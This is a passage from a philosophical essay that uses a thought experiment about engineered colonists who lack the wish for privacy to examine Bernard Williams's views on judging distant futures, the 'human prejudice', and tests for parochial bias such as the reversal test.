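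Nobody in the colony tests swords on passersby, and 98 percent of colonists accept its outlook. But anyone who suspends judgment out of respect for that outlook is respecting one that the founders designed and that 20,000 colonists reject.

### What Williams would leave to future people

In the last pages of the chapter, Williams turned to people in future societies. We are in an unusual position towards them. Our confrontation with their values may be purely notional, and yet we have some responsibility for those values, because we can try to fix them in advance or refuse to try. He argued as follows:

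1. To be confident in trying to make sure that future generations share our values, we would have to be confident in those values and also convinced that they are objective.
2. Confidence in our values is a good thing, if we can achieve it, but the conviction that they are objective is misguided.
3. Without that conviction, we have reason to stand back from affecting the future, just as we have reason to stand back from judging the past.

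Williams concluded that we "should not try to seal determinate values into future society". He thought we should still try to leave future people the resources for an adequate life and pass on what we take to be our knowledge, along with the habit of reflection and the practices of free inquiry that reflection needs. We have reason to pass on more than this to our own children, since anyone with ethical values tries to reproduce them, but what we teach our children does little to settle what remote generations will think. If new developments gave us more influence over those generations, Williams thought we would do better not to use it, except to pass on free inquiry and reflection.

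By this standard, the founders of both versions went wrong, because they used such influence to determine two particular wants. The founders in version A at least passed on their knowledge and the freedom to question it, while those in version B withheld the one inquiry that might have undone their work.

Williams admitted that his advice to hand on free inquiry is not neutral, because free inquiry requires some ways of living and excludes others. He said the same of a society devoted to what John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living", which is one sort of society among others and may rule out the lives most worth living.

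Free inquiry can also make people lose knowledge. Williams was interested in thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) gives "coward", "brutality" and "gratitude" as examples, and explains that people who share such a concept can have ethical knowledge, which disappears if they lose the concept. Suppose the colonists use the word "hoarding" for keeping one person's company to oneself. They agree about who is hoarding, and on Williams's account they can know it. If they read our love poems and start to wonder whether hoarding is so bad, they may stop using the word in that way and lose what they knew. The founders of version B could claim to have protected this knowledge.

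Williams did not think that ethical knowledge is always the best state, and he expected only disaster from suppressing reflection to preserve it. He compared this to a woman whose children have disrupted her life and who cannot get her old life back by killing them. The comparison fits the founders better than the colonists. The founders came from a world where people were already asking questions, and they made sure that their descendants would not ask one of those questions. The colonists have never asked it and are not trying to return to an earlier state.

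So on Williams's view, version B fails mainly because of what its founders did. He allowed that an unreflective traditional society could have ethical knowledge, and he did not fault its members for not reflecting. A judge can object to the founders' decision without claiming that each person in version B has a worse life than each person in version A.

### The Martians

Williams used a story about Martians to explain what would count as free agreement. The Martians threaten to destroy the planet unless human beings largely agree on a certain form of ethical life. After a couple of generations, and perhaps with some Martian technology, people do agree. Williams thought this agreement would not give that form of life an objective basis, since people would have accepted it only because of the threat.

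The Martians would then have to maintain the agreement. They could keep people aware of the terror, destroy their power of reflection, or supply a powerful myth to justify the arrangement. Williams accepted that if they did none of these things and people still lived in the same way, the Martians would have given them a satisfactory way of life, though perhaps not the only one. It would be satisfactory because people could live in it stably and reflectively, not because of the original threat.

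The founders of version B used a limited form of the second method, destroying reflection on a single subject. Their colony might have lasted without this, but nobody can tell by watching it. In version A, the colonists have read the records, argued about them and decided to stay as they are. By the standard of the Martian story, their way of life seems satisfactory, however it began.

However, the Martians threatened people who already had wants. If the new life had suited those people badly, it would probably have collapsed once the threat ended. The founders changed what people want, so their colony could be stable because its inhabitants no longer have the wishes that would have upset it. Stability is therefore weaker evidence in the colony than in Williams's story, but it is still some evidence, because the founders left every other want alone. The colonists might have found that communal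 life made it harder to care for the sick or get any work done, and in version A they could have acted on that.

### Founders who cannot leave values unset

Williams's advice is easiest to follow for people who can leave the future alone. Parents who decline to engineer their child's values still have a child whose values come from genes, upbringing and luck. Founders designing their descendants cannot stand back in this way. If they know how to remove jealousy and choose to leave it in, their descendants will be jealous partly because of that choice.

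The founders could draw each colonist's wants by lot, but someone would have to decide which wants went into the draw. They could instead copy ordinary human wants. This would keep their own purposes out of the design, which is a real advantage if they would rather not pay for things colonists might want, such as doors. But natural selection did not shape those wants for anyone's good, and a colonist who suffered badly from jealousy might ask why the founders had kept it. The founders could also avoid influencing their descendants by having none, but that would be a large decision to make for that reason alone.

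The advice makes more sense if we distinguish *setting* a value from *sealing* it, which means making it permanent. Founders have to set some values, because people who want nothing cannot deliberate about anything, but they do not have to seal them. The founders of version A set two wants and left their descendants able to change them, while the founders of version B did what they could to seal the same two wants.

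Sealing is a matter of degree, though. Suppose the colonists of version A can reverse the design only by a majority vote. The 20,000 dissenters would then need to win over 480,001 of the 980,000 people whom the founders had designed to be content, so the right to reverse would be of very little use. If each colonist could instead have their own change reversed, the dissenters could build a small town with doors, and curious colonists could stay there for a month before deciding. The founders would have set the same wants in both cases, but sealed them much less tightly in the second.

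If Williams was right that there is no route back from reflection, founders who pass on a habit of asking questions may bind their descendants more tightly than founders who pass on a liking for dormitories. But people who ask questions can revise most of their other values, including how much time they spend asking questions. The colonists of version B cannot even discover which of their values somebody chose for them. This difference is a good reason to pass on reflection, though it will not persuade a founder who does not care whether the colonists can change.

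### Why accidental values can call for restraint

According to the standpoint reply, people today are entitled to judge a distant future, while Williams used similar premises to argue for restraint towards distant people. These conclusions are compatible, because someone entitled to an opinion may have no use for it, or no right to impose it on others.

At the *Seminar with Bernard Williams* (1998) in Leuven, Williams rejected the assumption that an answer to an ethical question must be valid either for everyone or only for oneself. He said it could be valid for "us", meaning as many people as can meaningfully take part in the reflection. He thought some modern problems, and their answers, are peculiar to us. On this view, a judge can be confident that exclusive love belongs in *our* lives without deciding whether it belongs in the colonists' lives.

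The weak point in Williams's argument is its first step. He did not require parents to believe their values are objective before teaching them to their children, so it is unclear why founders need this belief before shaping their remote descendants. He might have answered that children can argue with their parents, while remote descendants cannot argue with founders, but many ordinary decisions with lasting effects also affect people who cannot argue back.

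Neurath's boat gives Williams's conclusion better support. A crew that fixes a plank permanently assumes that nobody will ever have a good reason to remove it, which requires much more confidence than using the plank today. Even someone who believes in objective values should hesitate to make their values permanent, since they could be wrong about which values are objective. This restraint does not depend on Williams's view of objectivity, and it applies only to making values permanent, not to judging them.

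Regina Rini, whose argument Queloz also reports, expects our distant descendants to find us morally hopeless, much as we find some past practices monstrous. She would sooner give up the belief in timeless moral truths than accept that we are hopeless. She seems to reject that possibility too quickly, since our descendants might be right about us. But her prediction shows why sealing is tempting, because founders who dread being judged by later generations can design descendants who will never think of judging them.

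The same restraint applies to people who dislike the colony. A present judge may oppose founding it and may teach children that it is good to matter most to somebody. But a judge who wants to make sure that no one can ever give up the wish for exclusive love is also trying to seal a value.

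## Deciding how far to favour one's own kind

A judge can leave later generations free to change their values and still hope that they will turn out like us. If asked why, the judge might say only that we are human beings, and that closing a door or having a best friend is part of how human beings live. Bernard Williams, who advised restraint towards the distant future, also wrote what may be the most influential defence of such reasons. His lecture *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006, after his death, is mostly about how we treat other animals, but it ends with imagined visitors from space who want to improve us.

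### Mattering to us

Williams began with the old assumption that human beings have a cosmic importance. Renaissance admirers of humanity believed this, and so did Luther, who thought human beings wretched but believed their wretchedness mattered enormously to God. Williams saw the same assumption in people who feel crushed by the size of the universe, since they think our cosmic importance is tiny. He thought we have no cosmic importance at all, large or small. If there is no cosmic point of view, our lives cannot fall short by cosmic standards, and we can only ask how much they matter to us.

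Human beings matter to us a great deal. When people hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they send help without asking anything more about who is inside. Critics such as Peter Singer call this favouritism "speciesism", by analogy with racism and sexism. Some critics complain that "she's human" is no better a reason than "he's white". Others think that anyone who favours human beings must believe that human beings matter more in an absolute sense. Williams answered that people who favour human beings need only mean that human beings matter more *to us*.

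Williams replied that racists and sexists have seldom relied on race or sex alone. When they had to defend themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they excluded. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. We could mention our languages and technology, but it is hard to see how these explain why we eat some animals and never one another. If we said that our abilities are simply better than those of insects, we would again be assuming a cosmic scale of importance. Williams did not think this difference from racism and sexism proved the preference for humans innocent. He admitted that a critic could take it as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes, and that no other animal can ask us to justify ourselves.

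He also asked the critics for their reasons. Singer thinks killing is more serious when the victim is a person, meaning a being aware of itself as existing over time, whatever its species. Williams asked why self-awareness should count when being human does not. If it counts because we value it, then we value human beings too. If it counts because a world with self-awareness is simply better, the critic is relying on absolute importance as well.

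### The impartial observer

Singer has a different answer, because he is a utilitarian. He thinks persons deserve special attention only because they can suffer in special ways. Utilitarians often explain impartial concern by imagining an observer who knows about every creature's suffering and cares about all of it equally. Judged against this observer, ordinary people care too much about those who are near or similar to them.

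Williams had two objections. The first was that the observer only observes, so it is unclear what each of us should do as a result. Animals cause one another a great deal of suffering, but Williams thought it crazy to conclude that we should police nature, and he found the utilitarians' practical excuses for not doing so unconvincing. His second, more fundamental objection was that taking on all the pain that creatures feel at one moment, even for a few seconds, would be unendurable, and that anyone who really acted on the experience would annihilate the planet. He thought we have good reason to care about strangers and animals, but that we do so by extending our human sympathies, and he pointed out that the word "humane" already covers kindness to animals.

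Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu both objected that Williams had described an observer who notices only suffering. Grau (2016) reports in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Singer said he had never held that only suffering counts. An observer who also noticed every pleasure would want to destroy the planet only if the misery outweighed everything good, and Singer thought only an extreme pessimist would assume that.

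Grau defends Williams. He thinks Williams chose the simplest kind of observer on purpose, because the objection applies to every kind. An observer who resembled us at all would be in such torment that the world's pleasures would be little consolation. Grau compares this with a scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would torture one small child to death to make everyone happy in the end. Alyosha says no. Grau suspects that philosophers who describe an observer calmly adding up pleasures and pains have never seriously tried to imagine one.

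He may be right about that, but people can be impartial without sharing the observer's experience. A relief official with one shipment of grain and two hungry provinces can find out how many people are starving in each. The official does not have to feel the hunger of 40,000 people, and feeling it would probably lead to a worse decision. Someone judging futures can likewise give a colonist's grief as much weight as our own without feeling all the grief in the colony. Singer's reply therefore seems to survive Grau's defence. Williams's question about action is harder to answer, because ranking outcomes impartially does not settle who should do what about them.

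### The managing aliens

At the end of the lecture, Williams imagined aliens who could argue with us. Hostile invaders did not interest him much, since we would simply defend ourselves. He found a harder case in aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much attachment to one's own species or culture makes a society unstable, so they plan to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

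Williams expected human beings to divide into collaborators and resisters. The collaborators would appeal to principles they share with the aliens, while the resisters would call on everyone to stand up for humanity. He compared the resisters to an ethnic group defending its identity against assimilation. He meant the comparison to show that loyalty to one's species is an intelligible ethical idea. We already use this idea whenever we give a creature special consideration for being human, but we never have to state it, because no other species on Earth can appeal to a loyalty of its own.

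Williams then supposed that the aliens, still fair-minded and well informed, might conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that their part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Some collaborators would refuse to go along with that, but by their own principles they could not be sure their refusal was more than another self-serving prejudice. Williams thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

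Singer was willing to answer Williams's question. According to Grau, he thought it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever find that removing us was the only way to prevent much greater misery. But if it were, he said, we should reject our tribal instincts and reply, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Savulescu answered that self-interest might make it rational to resist. Grau objects that Williams was asking whether a universal *morality* could permit resistance. Grau doubts that the two camps will ever fully agree, because one accepts as a consequence of its theory what the other sees as a refutation of that theory.

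Like the managing aliens, the founders of the colony removed human peculiarities that they presumably thought people would be better off without. But the aliens would be changing people who already love somebody, whereas the founders shaped people who did not yet exist and had no attachments to lose. A judge who would join the resistance to save a marriage could not object to the founders for that reason. If the judge later brought the colony a drug that restored the wish for privacy, and wanted everyone to take it, the colonists would be the ones resisting a change to their lives.

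### Savulescu on enhanced beings

Savulescu criticised Williams in a chapter on what we would owe to beings with much greater abilities than ours. He defends personism, the view that the capacities that make someone a person, such as rationality and self-consciousness, are what matter morally. He argues that belonging to a species depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom, and that these facts have no moral significance in themselves. He also denies that personists need a cosmic scale of importance, since they can appeal to properties that human beings value and to the badness of suffering.

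He does not accept that the structure of the human prejudice sets it apart from racism. Racists could drop their false claims about intelligence and treat race as a basic reason, just as Williams treats humanity, and racism would be no better for it. Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu (2016), in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, suggest why the two have seemed so different. As far as we know, everyone who can understand the words "that is a human being" belongs to the favoured group, whereas racists have always had to deal with people who understood their claims and lost out because of them.

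Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu also reconsider the burning building in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, a chapter from the same year (2016). If rescuers heard that the human beings inside were permanently unconscious, it would be much less obvious that they should send everything they had. The philosophers conclude that we are moved in the original case by the assumption that the human beings inside are persons. If the rescuers had to choose between a permanently unconscious human being and a benevolent extraterrestrial who was a person, they should save the extraterrestrial.

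Savulescu also imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably would not mind very much, and he concludes that species does not matter to us. Grau thinks this shows only that the *biologist's* idea of a species does not matter. People talked about human beings long before they knew about genes, and the everyday idea of a human being includes attitudes about how to treat one another. Our silicon neighbours would still be human in that sense.

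Grau takes part of this defence from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who pointed out that we do not eat our dead. A corpse has no rationality or self-awareness to respect, so personism does not easily explain the practice. Diamond thinks such practices help form our idea of a human being. She has also argued that Singer and others misread Williams's lecture, which she connects with his wider criticism of moral theories. Grau adds an example from Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that every child has a right to learn a language but that even the cleverest chimpanzee does not.

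*In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) traces the dispute to the concepts each side is willing to use. Many supporters of genetic enhancement want to settle its ethics by asking about rights, duties, benefits and harms, while Williams's sympathisers also want to ask what it means to be human. Patrone concludes that there is nothing obviously wrong with being a speciesist.

These replies answer the complaint that humanity is merely a biological category, but they do less to answer the comparison with racism. A nation might base its idea of "our people" on centuries of songs and burial customs, and leave out a minority who had lived there just as long. That idea could be as rich as our idea of a human being, and excluding the minority would still be unjust. Grau argues only that being human can matter morally, and does not try to say when or how much.

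Another objection concerns how much any such loyalty could justify. Jeff McMahan points out in *Bernard Williams: A Reminiscence* that special relationships affect our reasons to help people far more than our reasons not to harm them. A mother has a stronger reason to rescue her own child than to rescue a stranger, but her reason not to kill the stranger is almost as strong as her reason not to kill the child. McMahan adds that some relationships justify more favouritism than others, and that belonging to the same species, like belonging to the same race, justifies far less than parenthood does. Neither point depends on personism, and the replies on Williams's behalf do not refute either. A judge who accepts both might help human beings a little more than others, but could not use loyalty to humanity to justify harming anyone.

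### Values that come from us need not be about us

According to the standpoint reply, all evaluation starts from the evaluator's present values, so a human judge starts from human values. It does not follow that the judge should favour humanity, because the source of a value (whoever holds it) is distinct from its object (whatever it concerns). A marine biologist's concern for whales comes from a human being but is about whales. Similarly, a father may want his daughter to live by her own convictions, even where they conflict with his.

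| Value | Who holds it | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to humanity | A present judge | Human beings |
| Equal concern for all suffering | A present judge | Every creature that can suffer |
| Pride in communal life | A colonist | Other colonists |
| Pity for people behind locked doors | A colonist | Us |

The standpoint reply allows the people in the table to judge by the values they hold. It gives someone judging today no reason to favour loyalty to humanity over equal concern for all suffering. Williams's defenders can accept this. Grau writes that our ethics comes from us, so it is no surprise that so much of it is about us, but he adds that the connection is not necessary.

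Russell (2018), in *Bernard Williams: Ethics from a human point of view*, explains that for Williams, people would have no reason to want their lives to go on without their particular attachments and projects. On this view, an ethics that required people to reason from no particular standpoint would ignore what makes their lives worth living. This is a good reason to let people have attachments, but it does not settle what they should be attached to, since someone could build a life around whales or around the colony's success.

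The distinction also weakens Williams's case against Singer. In a 2010 review for The New York Review of Books, Thomas Nagel notes that Singer uses the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's phrase "the point of view of the universe" as a metaphor for the human ability to care equally about the welfare of every creature that can feel. If so, impartial concern comes from us just as much as loyalty to humanity does. Williams may be right that nothing in the cosmos supports impartial concern, but the same is true of loyalty to humanity, so someone who wants to favour human beings needs a further argument.

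### Cohen on keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen, who worried about how studying at Oxford had affected his beliefs, made one such argument late in his life. He thought we should be biased towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with better ones. Kahane and colleagues quote his example of a college that teaches only undergraduates. Some new professors want to admit doctoral students, which would improve the undergraduates' education and so serve the college's purpose. A long-standing professor may still object, because teaching only undergraduates is part of the college's identity, which its members may legitimately want to preserve.

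Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing something that exists. In *particular valuing*, we value a thing that is good in itself as the particular thing it is, beyond the amount of goodness it contains. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with the Great Pyramid. We might reasonably refuse to demolish it even if we could then build a finer pyramid on the same site. In *personal valuing*, we value a thing because of its connection with us. A family may keep a shabby dining table because a dead relative made it, although nobody else would want it.

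Cohen applied both to human beings. He said he would not want to eliminate all our bad features, even if genetic manipulation could remove envy, because they are part of the package we cherish. He thought we have reason to preserve human beings because they are valuable creatures, and also because "they are us". He accepted that a large enough improvement could outweigh these reasons, but thought we should then regret what we had lost. Critics suspect that this attitude is only status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever exists. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised a "reversal test" for this bias.

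Even if Cohen was right, his argument protects existing valuable things only from destruction or replacement. Founders who settle a million people on an empty planet replace nothing if the rest of humanity goes on as before. A plan to redesign everyone's descendants would make exclusive love disappear, so Cohen's argument would give a present judge a serious reason to object. The colonists could later use the same argument themselves. After three hundred years, with its own jokes and funeral customs, the colony would also be an existing valuable thing, and its inhabitants could cite Cohen against anyone who wanted to change how they live.

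### Agar on what is valuable for human beings

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement, by which he means improving our abilities to levels far beyond anything now possible for human beings. He argues from a position he calls species-relativism, which holds that members of one species may rightly value certain experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. For example, someone with a vastly faster mind might find our conversations unbearably slow. That person would not be mistaken, and neither are we when we enjoy talking to our friends. But we would have a good reason not to become such a person, because we would lose something we rightly value now.

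This explains how people can prefer human ways of living without claiming that they are the best. The colonists have ordinary intelligence and memories, so they are not radically enhanced. But they lack two wants on which many human values depend, so a judge could extend Agar's idea to them. A judge who could take a drug and join the colony would then have a good reason to refuse it, but no reason to think that the colonists live badly, because exclusive love could be valuable for us and have no value for people who do not want it. Agar's view resembles the relativism of distance in this respect, though it depends on the nature of the creatures and not on whether we could adopt their outlook.

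Agar has also written about beings whose moral status would be higher than ours, so that their needs would come before our own. He argues that we have no obligation to create them, because if we don't, those needs will never arise. Savulescu, whom Grau quotes on this point, thinks we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Agar seems right that nobody wrongs these beings by not creating them, but his argument applies only before they exist. If somebody did create them, their needs would be real, and we could not ignore those needs just because we had no obligation to create the beings.

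### Partiality based on a shared history

Although Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu reject Williams's argument, they think opponents of radical enhancement could make a better one. Most people believe a person may save their own mother from a fire before a stranger, but not that a white person may save another white person before someone of another race. A defence of partiality has to explain this difference. Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu suggest that partiality is reasonable when it rests on a valuable relationship, and borrow an account of such relationships from Thomas Hurka's defence of national loyalty.

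Hurka thinks that people's reasons to favour each other depend on whether they have a history together and whether that history has produced anything good. A man has no reason to favour a perfect copy of his wife as he favours her, because he has shared no life with the copy. Two former SS soldiers do share a history, but it was evil and gives them no reason to favour each other. Most citizens of a country never meet, but together they may have created something good, such as a national health service. Hurka thinks this can justify some partiality, though less than close relationships do.

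Humanity may qualify in the same way. Kahane and colleagues point out that humans developed the capacities that make them persons over a history they share with no other species. Humans have also produced science and art, and most people believe the good in this history outweighs the bad. Kahane and colleagues add that our lives may go better when we feel part of a common human enterprise, even if we will never meet its other members.

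Their papers differ a little on how much this justifies. Pugh and colleagues imagine a fire with a human person in one room and an extraterrestrial person in another. They find it plausible that a rescuer with time to save only one may choose the human being. But they call the reason for this choice very weak, and suggest that considerations of personhood may have to come first. If so, partiality would only break ties. If each person counts equally, a rescuer who could save either forty human persons or forty-one extraterrestrial persons would have to save the forty-one. Since exact ties are rare, loyalty to humanity would hardly ever make a difference. Kahane and colleagues allow more. They think we might be permitted to save humanity even if an alien civilisation were objectively more valuable, just as people may sometimes put their families before the greatest good.

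Partiality can count for more when we are deciding whom to create. Nobody is harmed by never existing, so we do not wrong superior "posthumans" if we decline to replace ourselves with them. Kahane and colleagues accept that partiality can give us a reason to decline, even if the change would be a clear benefit from an impartial perspective, but they deny that it gives us a reason to oppose every enhancement. Longer lives, for example, might help us keep abilities that we value and now lose with age.

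It also doesn't rule out large changes if they happen slowly. The three philosophers compare humanity to a single person. An old woman may remember nothing of being five, but she remembers being forty, at forty she remembered being twenty, and so on back to five. On one common theory, these overlapping links make her the same person as the girl. Humanity might change just as much over many generations without breaking its shared history.

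This argument has a gap, because favouring certain people is not the same as preserving their characteristics. A woman who is partial to her brother will lend him money before she lends it to a stranger, but her partiality gives her no particular reason to preserve his bad temper. Human beings have developed both jealousy and friendship over their history, and their partiality to one another is no guide to which they should pass on. A judge could answer that exclusive love is one of the good things our history has produced. But the judge would then be assuming that exclusive love is valuable, which is what the judge and the colonists disagree about.

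### Whether the colonists are "us"

The colonists are much less foreign to us than Williams's aliens. They could probably still have children with us, and they belong to humanity in the everyday sense too, since they raise families of a sort and sit with the dying. They also share our history. Their language and medicine developed from ours, and their designers were human beings like us. Most of us share in the history of achievements like inventing writing and abolishing smallpox without having contributed to them, and so do the colonists.

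Partiality to humanity is supposed to let us resist sudden and radical transformations. The founders made their change in a single generation, so it was sudden, but it is hard to call it radical. Someone who lost the wish for privacy after an illness would still be the same person to their family. By contrast, a thousand years of small and popular improvements might produce people who found every human story incomprehensible. If sharing a history is what counts, a gradual change could preserve the link while removing nearly everything we now recognise. The colonists would be closer to us than those people in nearly every other way.

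The colonists of version B are in the same position, except that they will never ask about one part of their history. That part is still theirs, just as a man who has no interest in his grandparents is still their grandson.

Having *made* the colonists also matters, apart from any likeness. Parents owe their children care that they do not owe to strangers, and they owe it before they know what the children will be like. The founders, and anyone who helped them, would likewise owe the colonists more than they owed to aliens with the same needs. They would owe this however strange the colonists were, since they chose the strangeness. The first generation would probably also have human teachers and nurses, who might come to love them.

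This reason could apply to successors who were not biologically human. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* holds that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, and argues that some possible AIs would deserve consideration similar to ours. On this view, a successor's relationships with the people who raised it might matter, but what it is made of would not matter in itself.

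If the colonists are us, loyalty to humanity gives a judge no reason to count against them. It would give someone with one place left in a lifeboat no reason to choose a visitor from Earth over a colonist, though it would favour a colonist over an alien. It also cannot settle whether founders should choose the colony or an ordinary settlement, because human beings will live there either way.

The judge is left with attachment to a way of life, which may be perfectly reasonable. Williams used the Basques as an example of a group with an identity to defend. A Basque grandmother may hope that her grandchildren will speak Basque, teach them songs in it, and be sad if they grow up speaking only Spanish. She need not think they are worse off, and she would be a poor grandmother if she loved them less. A present judge can hope in the same way that future people will have best friends and doors they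 can close. If two settlements would be equally good for the people who lived in them, this hope could be reason enough to choose one over the other. It would not justify choosing the settlement where people would suffer more, or giving the colonists worse hospitals because they had turned out differently.

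## Testing a verdict for parochialism

A present judge who advises against the colony may have good reasons, or may be discounting the colonists merely because they are not like us. Introspection is a poor way to find out, since people who are being parochial seldom notice it. The judge can do better by running some checks on the verdict. Because these checks use facts and values the judge already has, they need no neutral standpoint, but they also cannot prove the verdict right.

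### Letting an ancestor judge us

One check is to imagine somebody in the past using the standpoint reply against us. Suppose a devout English judge in 1650 is appalled by the idea of a future England in which Catholics, Baptists, Jews and atheists may all worship or not, as they please. If we tell him that his horror comes from his upbringing, he can answer that our approval comes from ours. According to the standpoint reply, he is as entitled to judge us as we are to judge the colony. But most of us think he is badly wrong about toleration, so a person can be entitled to judge and still be wrong.

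To find out where he went wrong, we can separate his reasons and look for similar ones in the case against the colony.

| The judge's reason in 1650 | What kind of claim it is | A similar claim about the colony |
|---|---|---|
| A country with several churches will fall into civil war | A prediction | People without exclusive attachments will neglect their children |
| God sends plague and bad harvests to nations that permit heresy | A claim about causes | Constant company makes people ill |
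| Heretical preachers lead their followers to eternal torment | A claim about the world that nobody alive can check | Colonists are missing something they cannot notice |
| A nation ought to worship God with one voice, even if disunity harms nobody | A value | Everyone ought to matter most to somebody |

The prediction had some basis in 1650, since England had just fought civil wars that were partly about religion. But many countries have since had several churches and no civil war. Even in 1650, he could have asked merchants about Amsterdam, where people of different faiths lived side by side and grew rich. He could also have compared harvests. A present-day judge should check the first two claims about the colony in the same way, and drop them if there is no evidence for them.

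The claim about torment is harder to classify. If it were true, a preacher who misled a hundred people would do more harm than someone who poisoned a well, and nearly everyone would want to stop him. So much of our disagreement with the judge of 1650 may be about what the world is like, even though no observation could settle it. Only his wish for a single national church, whatever the consequences, plainly reflects a difference in values.

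Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism*, a proposal for the systematic study of how values may change, notes that people can also stay committed to an abstract value, such as justice or friendship, while changing their idea of what it involves. The judge of 1650 wanted people to have sincere faith. Many later Christians shared that value but rejected his policy because they concluded that fines and prisons could not produce sincere faith. The colonists may likewise value friendship as much as we do but have a different idea of it.

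After this sorting, a judge may find that the case against the colony consisted mostly of unchecked predictions. If a difference of value remains, sorting cannot settle it. The judge of 1650, for example, might learn everything we know about harvests and civil wars and still want there to be only one church.

The choice of ancestor also matters. An opponent of slavery in 1650 who foresaw the growth of the Atlantic slave trade would also have been appalled, and rightly, so horror at the future is not in itself a sign of parochialism.

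### Whether progress is an illusion of hindsight

The judge of 1650 can reasonably reply that we think values have improved since his time, but we measure the improvement by our own values, and any history will seem to have been heading towards where it ended.

A simple model shows how strong this effect is. Imagine that a society's view on some question is a position on a line, and that at each step chance moves it one unit to the left or right with equal probability. Let *S*ₜ be the position after *t* steps and *S*_T the final position, where we are now. The distance between them depends only on the *T* − *t* steps still to come. If we square the sum of those steps, we get the square of each step, which is always 1, plus products of different steps, which average out to 0 because the steps are independent. So the expected squared distance is

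E[(*S*_T − *S*ₜ)²] = *T* − *t*.

Over 100 steps, this falls from 100 at the start to 36 at step 64. The typical distance is its square root, which falls from 10 to 6 over the same period and reaches 0 at step 100. A historian living at step 100 would see a long approach to the values of their own day, although nothing had steered change toward those values.

The same historian would be gloomy about the future, because after another 36 steps society's position will typically be 6 units away from where it is now. Pure drift therefore looks like progress in the past and decline in the future. This effect alone may account for some of a present judge's dislike of remote societies.

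The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a version with 26 values in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025). A society may rate each value, such as racial equality or sexual purity, anywhere from −1 to +1. If the values drift independently, chance fluctuations partly cancel, so the apparent approach to present values will usually be smoother than it is with one value.

We would expect to see an approach to our own values whether history was improving or drifting, so seeing one is hardly evidence for either, and the objection does not show that there has been no moral progress. Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, answers it by separating the two ideas in his title. He reserves "progress" for changes that we have good reason to consider improvements, for instance because they came from better knowledge or reasoning. Someone who welcomes the growing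 acceptance of homosexuality can point to the people it has spared from prison, and doesn't have to argue that it must be good because it came later. Karnofsky accepts that he has little to offer readers who regard even this as a random change.

Schwitzgebel suggests that surveying the values of many cultures over centuries or millennia could help to tell progress from drift. If societies tend to improve, cultures that start far from certain values should move towards them, with setbacks, and cultures that reach them should tend to keep them. If values only drift, none should be especially hard to leave, and a trend in one culture should be as likely to run the opposite way in another as the same way. He prefers comparisons between cultures because a trend within one culture may continue through momentum alone. One of his readers points out that a random walk that tends to keep going in the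 same direction can look very much like moral progress.

The simple model suggests a similar test. Suppose a second society starts where ours did and drifts separately for 100 steps. Our position at step *t* is separated from its final position by *t* of our steps and 100 of its own, so the expected squared distance is 100 + *t*. The typical distance rises from 10 at the start to about 12.8 at step 64 and 14.1 at the end. Drift therefore makes our past seem to approach our own present but not another society's. If our history had moved steadily towards values that a separate society also reached, we would have reason to look for an explanation other than drift.

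That explanation might still have nothing to do with morality. One society may have conquered or imitated the other. After a comment from François Kammerer, Schwitzgebel added the possibility that history has an arc because capitalism spreads the values that suit it. We therefore also need to know why people changed their minds. They may have learned that toleration did not lead to war and heard from people they used to silence, or the dissenters may have been driven out. People could have justified the first kind of change to their earlier selves.

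The colonists could make the same mistake as our historian. Three hundred years after the founding, they may look back on generations of gradual improvement in how households share their evenings. This would tell them very little about whether they should live in shared households at all.

### The reversal test

People may also favour the present because it is the present. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The researchers offered everyone six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 percent of the customers with reliable service chose to keep what they had, and fewer than 6 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. But 58 percent of the customers with unreliable service also chose to keep what they had, and fewer than 6 percent chose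 the more reliable service. It is unlikely that both groups already happened to have the service that suited them.

Bostrom and Ord devised their test for people who oppose making human beings more intelligent. It works as follows:

1. Somebody thinks that changing a certain quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask that person about changing the same quantity in the opposite direction.
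3. If they think this would be bad too, they must explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less.
4. If they cannot explain it, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning behind the third step is that most quantities could take many values, and only a few are better than all the values near them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present value were one of those few. The test does not show that the change would be good, since somebody may be able to explain why the present value is better than those nearby.

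Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds of explanation for why the present amount of something should not be changed. Evolution may have fixed it at a good level, as it probably did with the size of the human heart. Changing it may be too burdensome, which is why Americans still measure in inches. The change may risk serious harm. Finally, some people hold that we have moral reasons to benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, but none to create better-off people in their place.

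For the colony, the test might begin with how strongly people wish to come first with somebody. If a judge thinks it would be bad to weaken this wish, we can ask whether it would be good to strengthen it. People would then mind more when a husband had lunch with an old friend, and a child might be miserable at having to share a grandmother. A judge who doesn't want that either has to explain why human beings have just the right amount of possessiveness. Evolution is a weak explanation, because a wish that helped our ancestors to leave descendants need not make anyone happy. The difficulty of changing habits is a weak explanation too, because the colonists have never had these habits.

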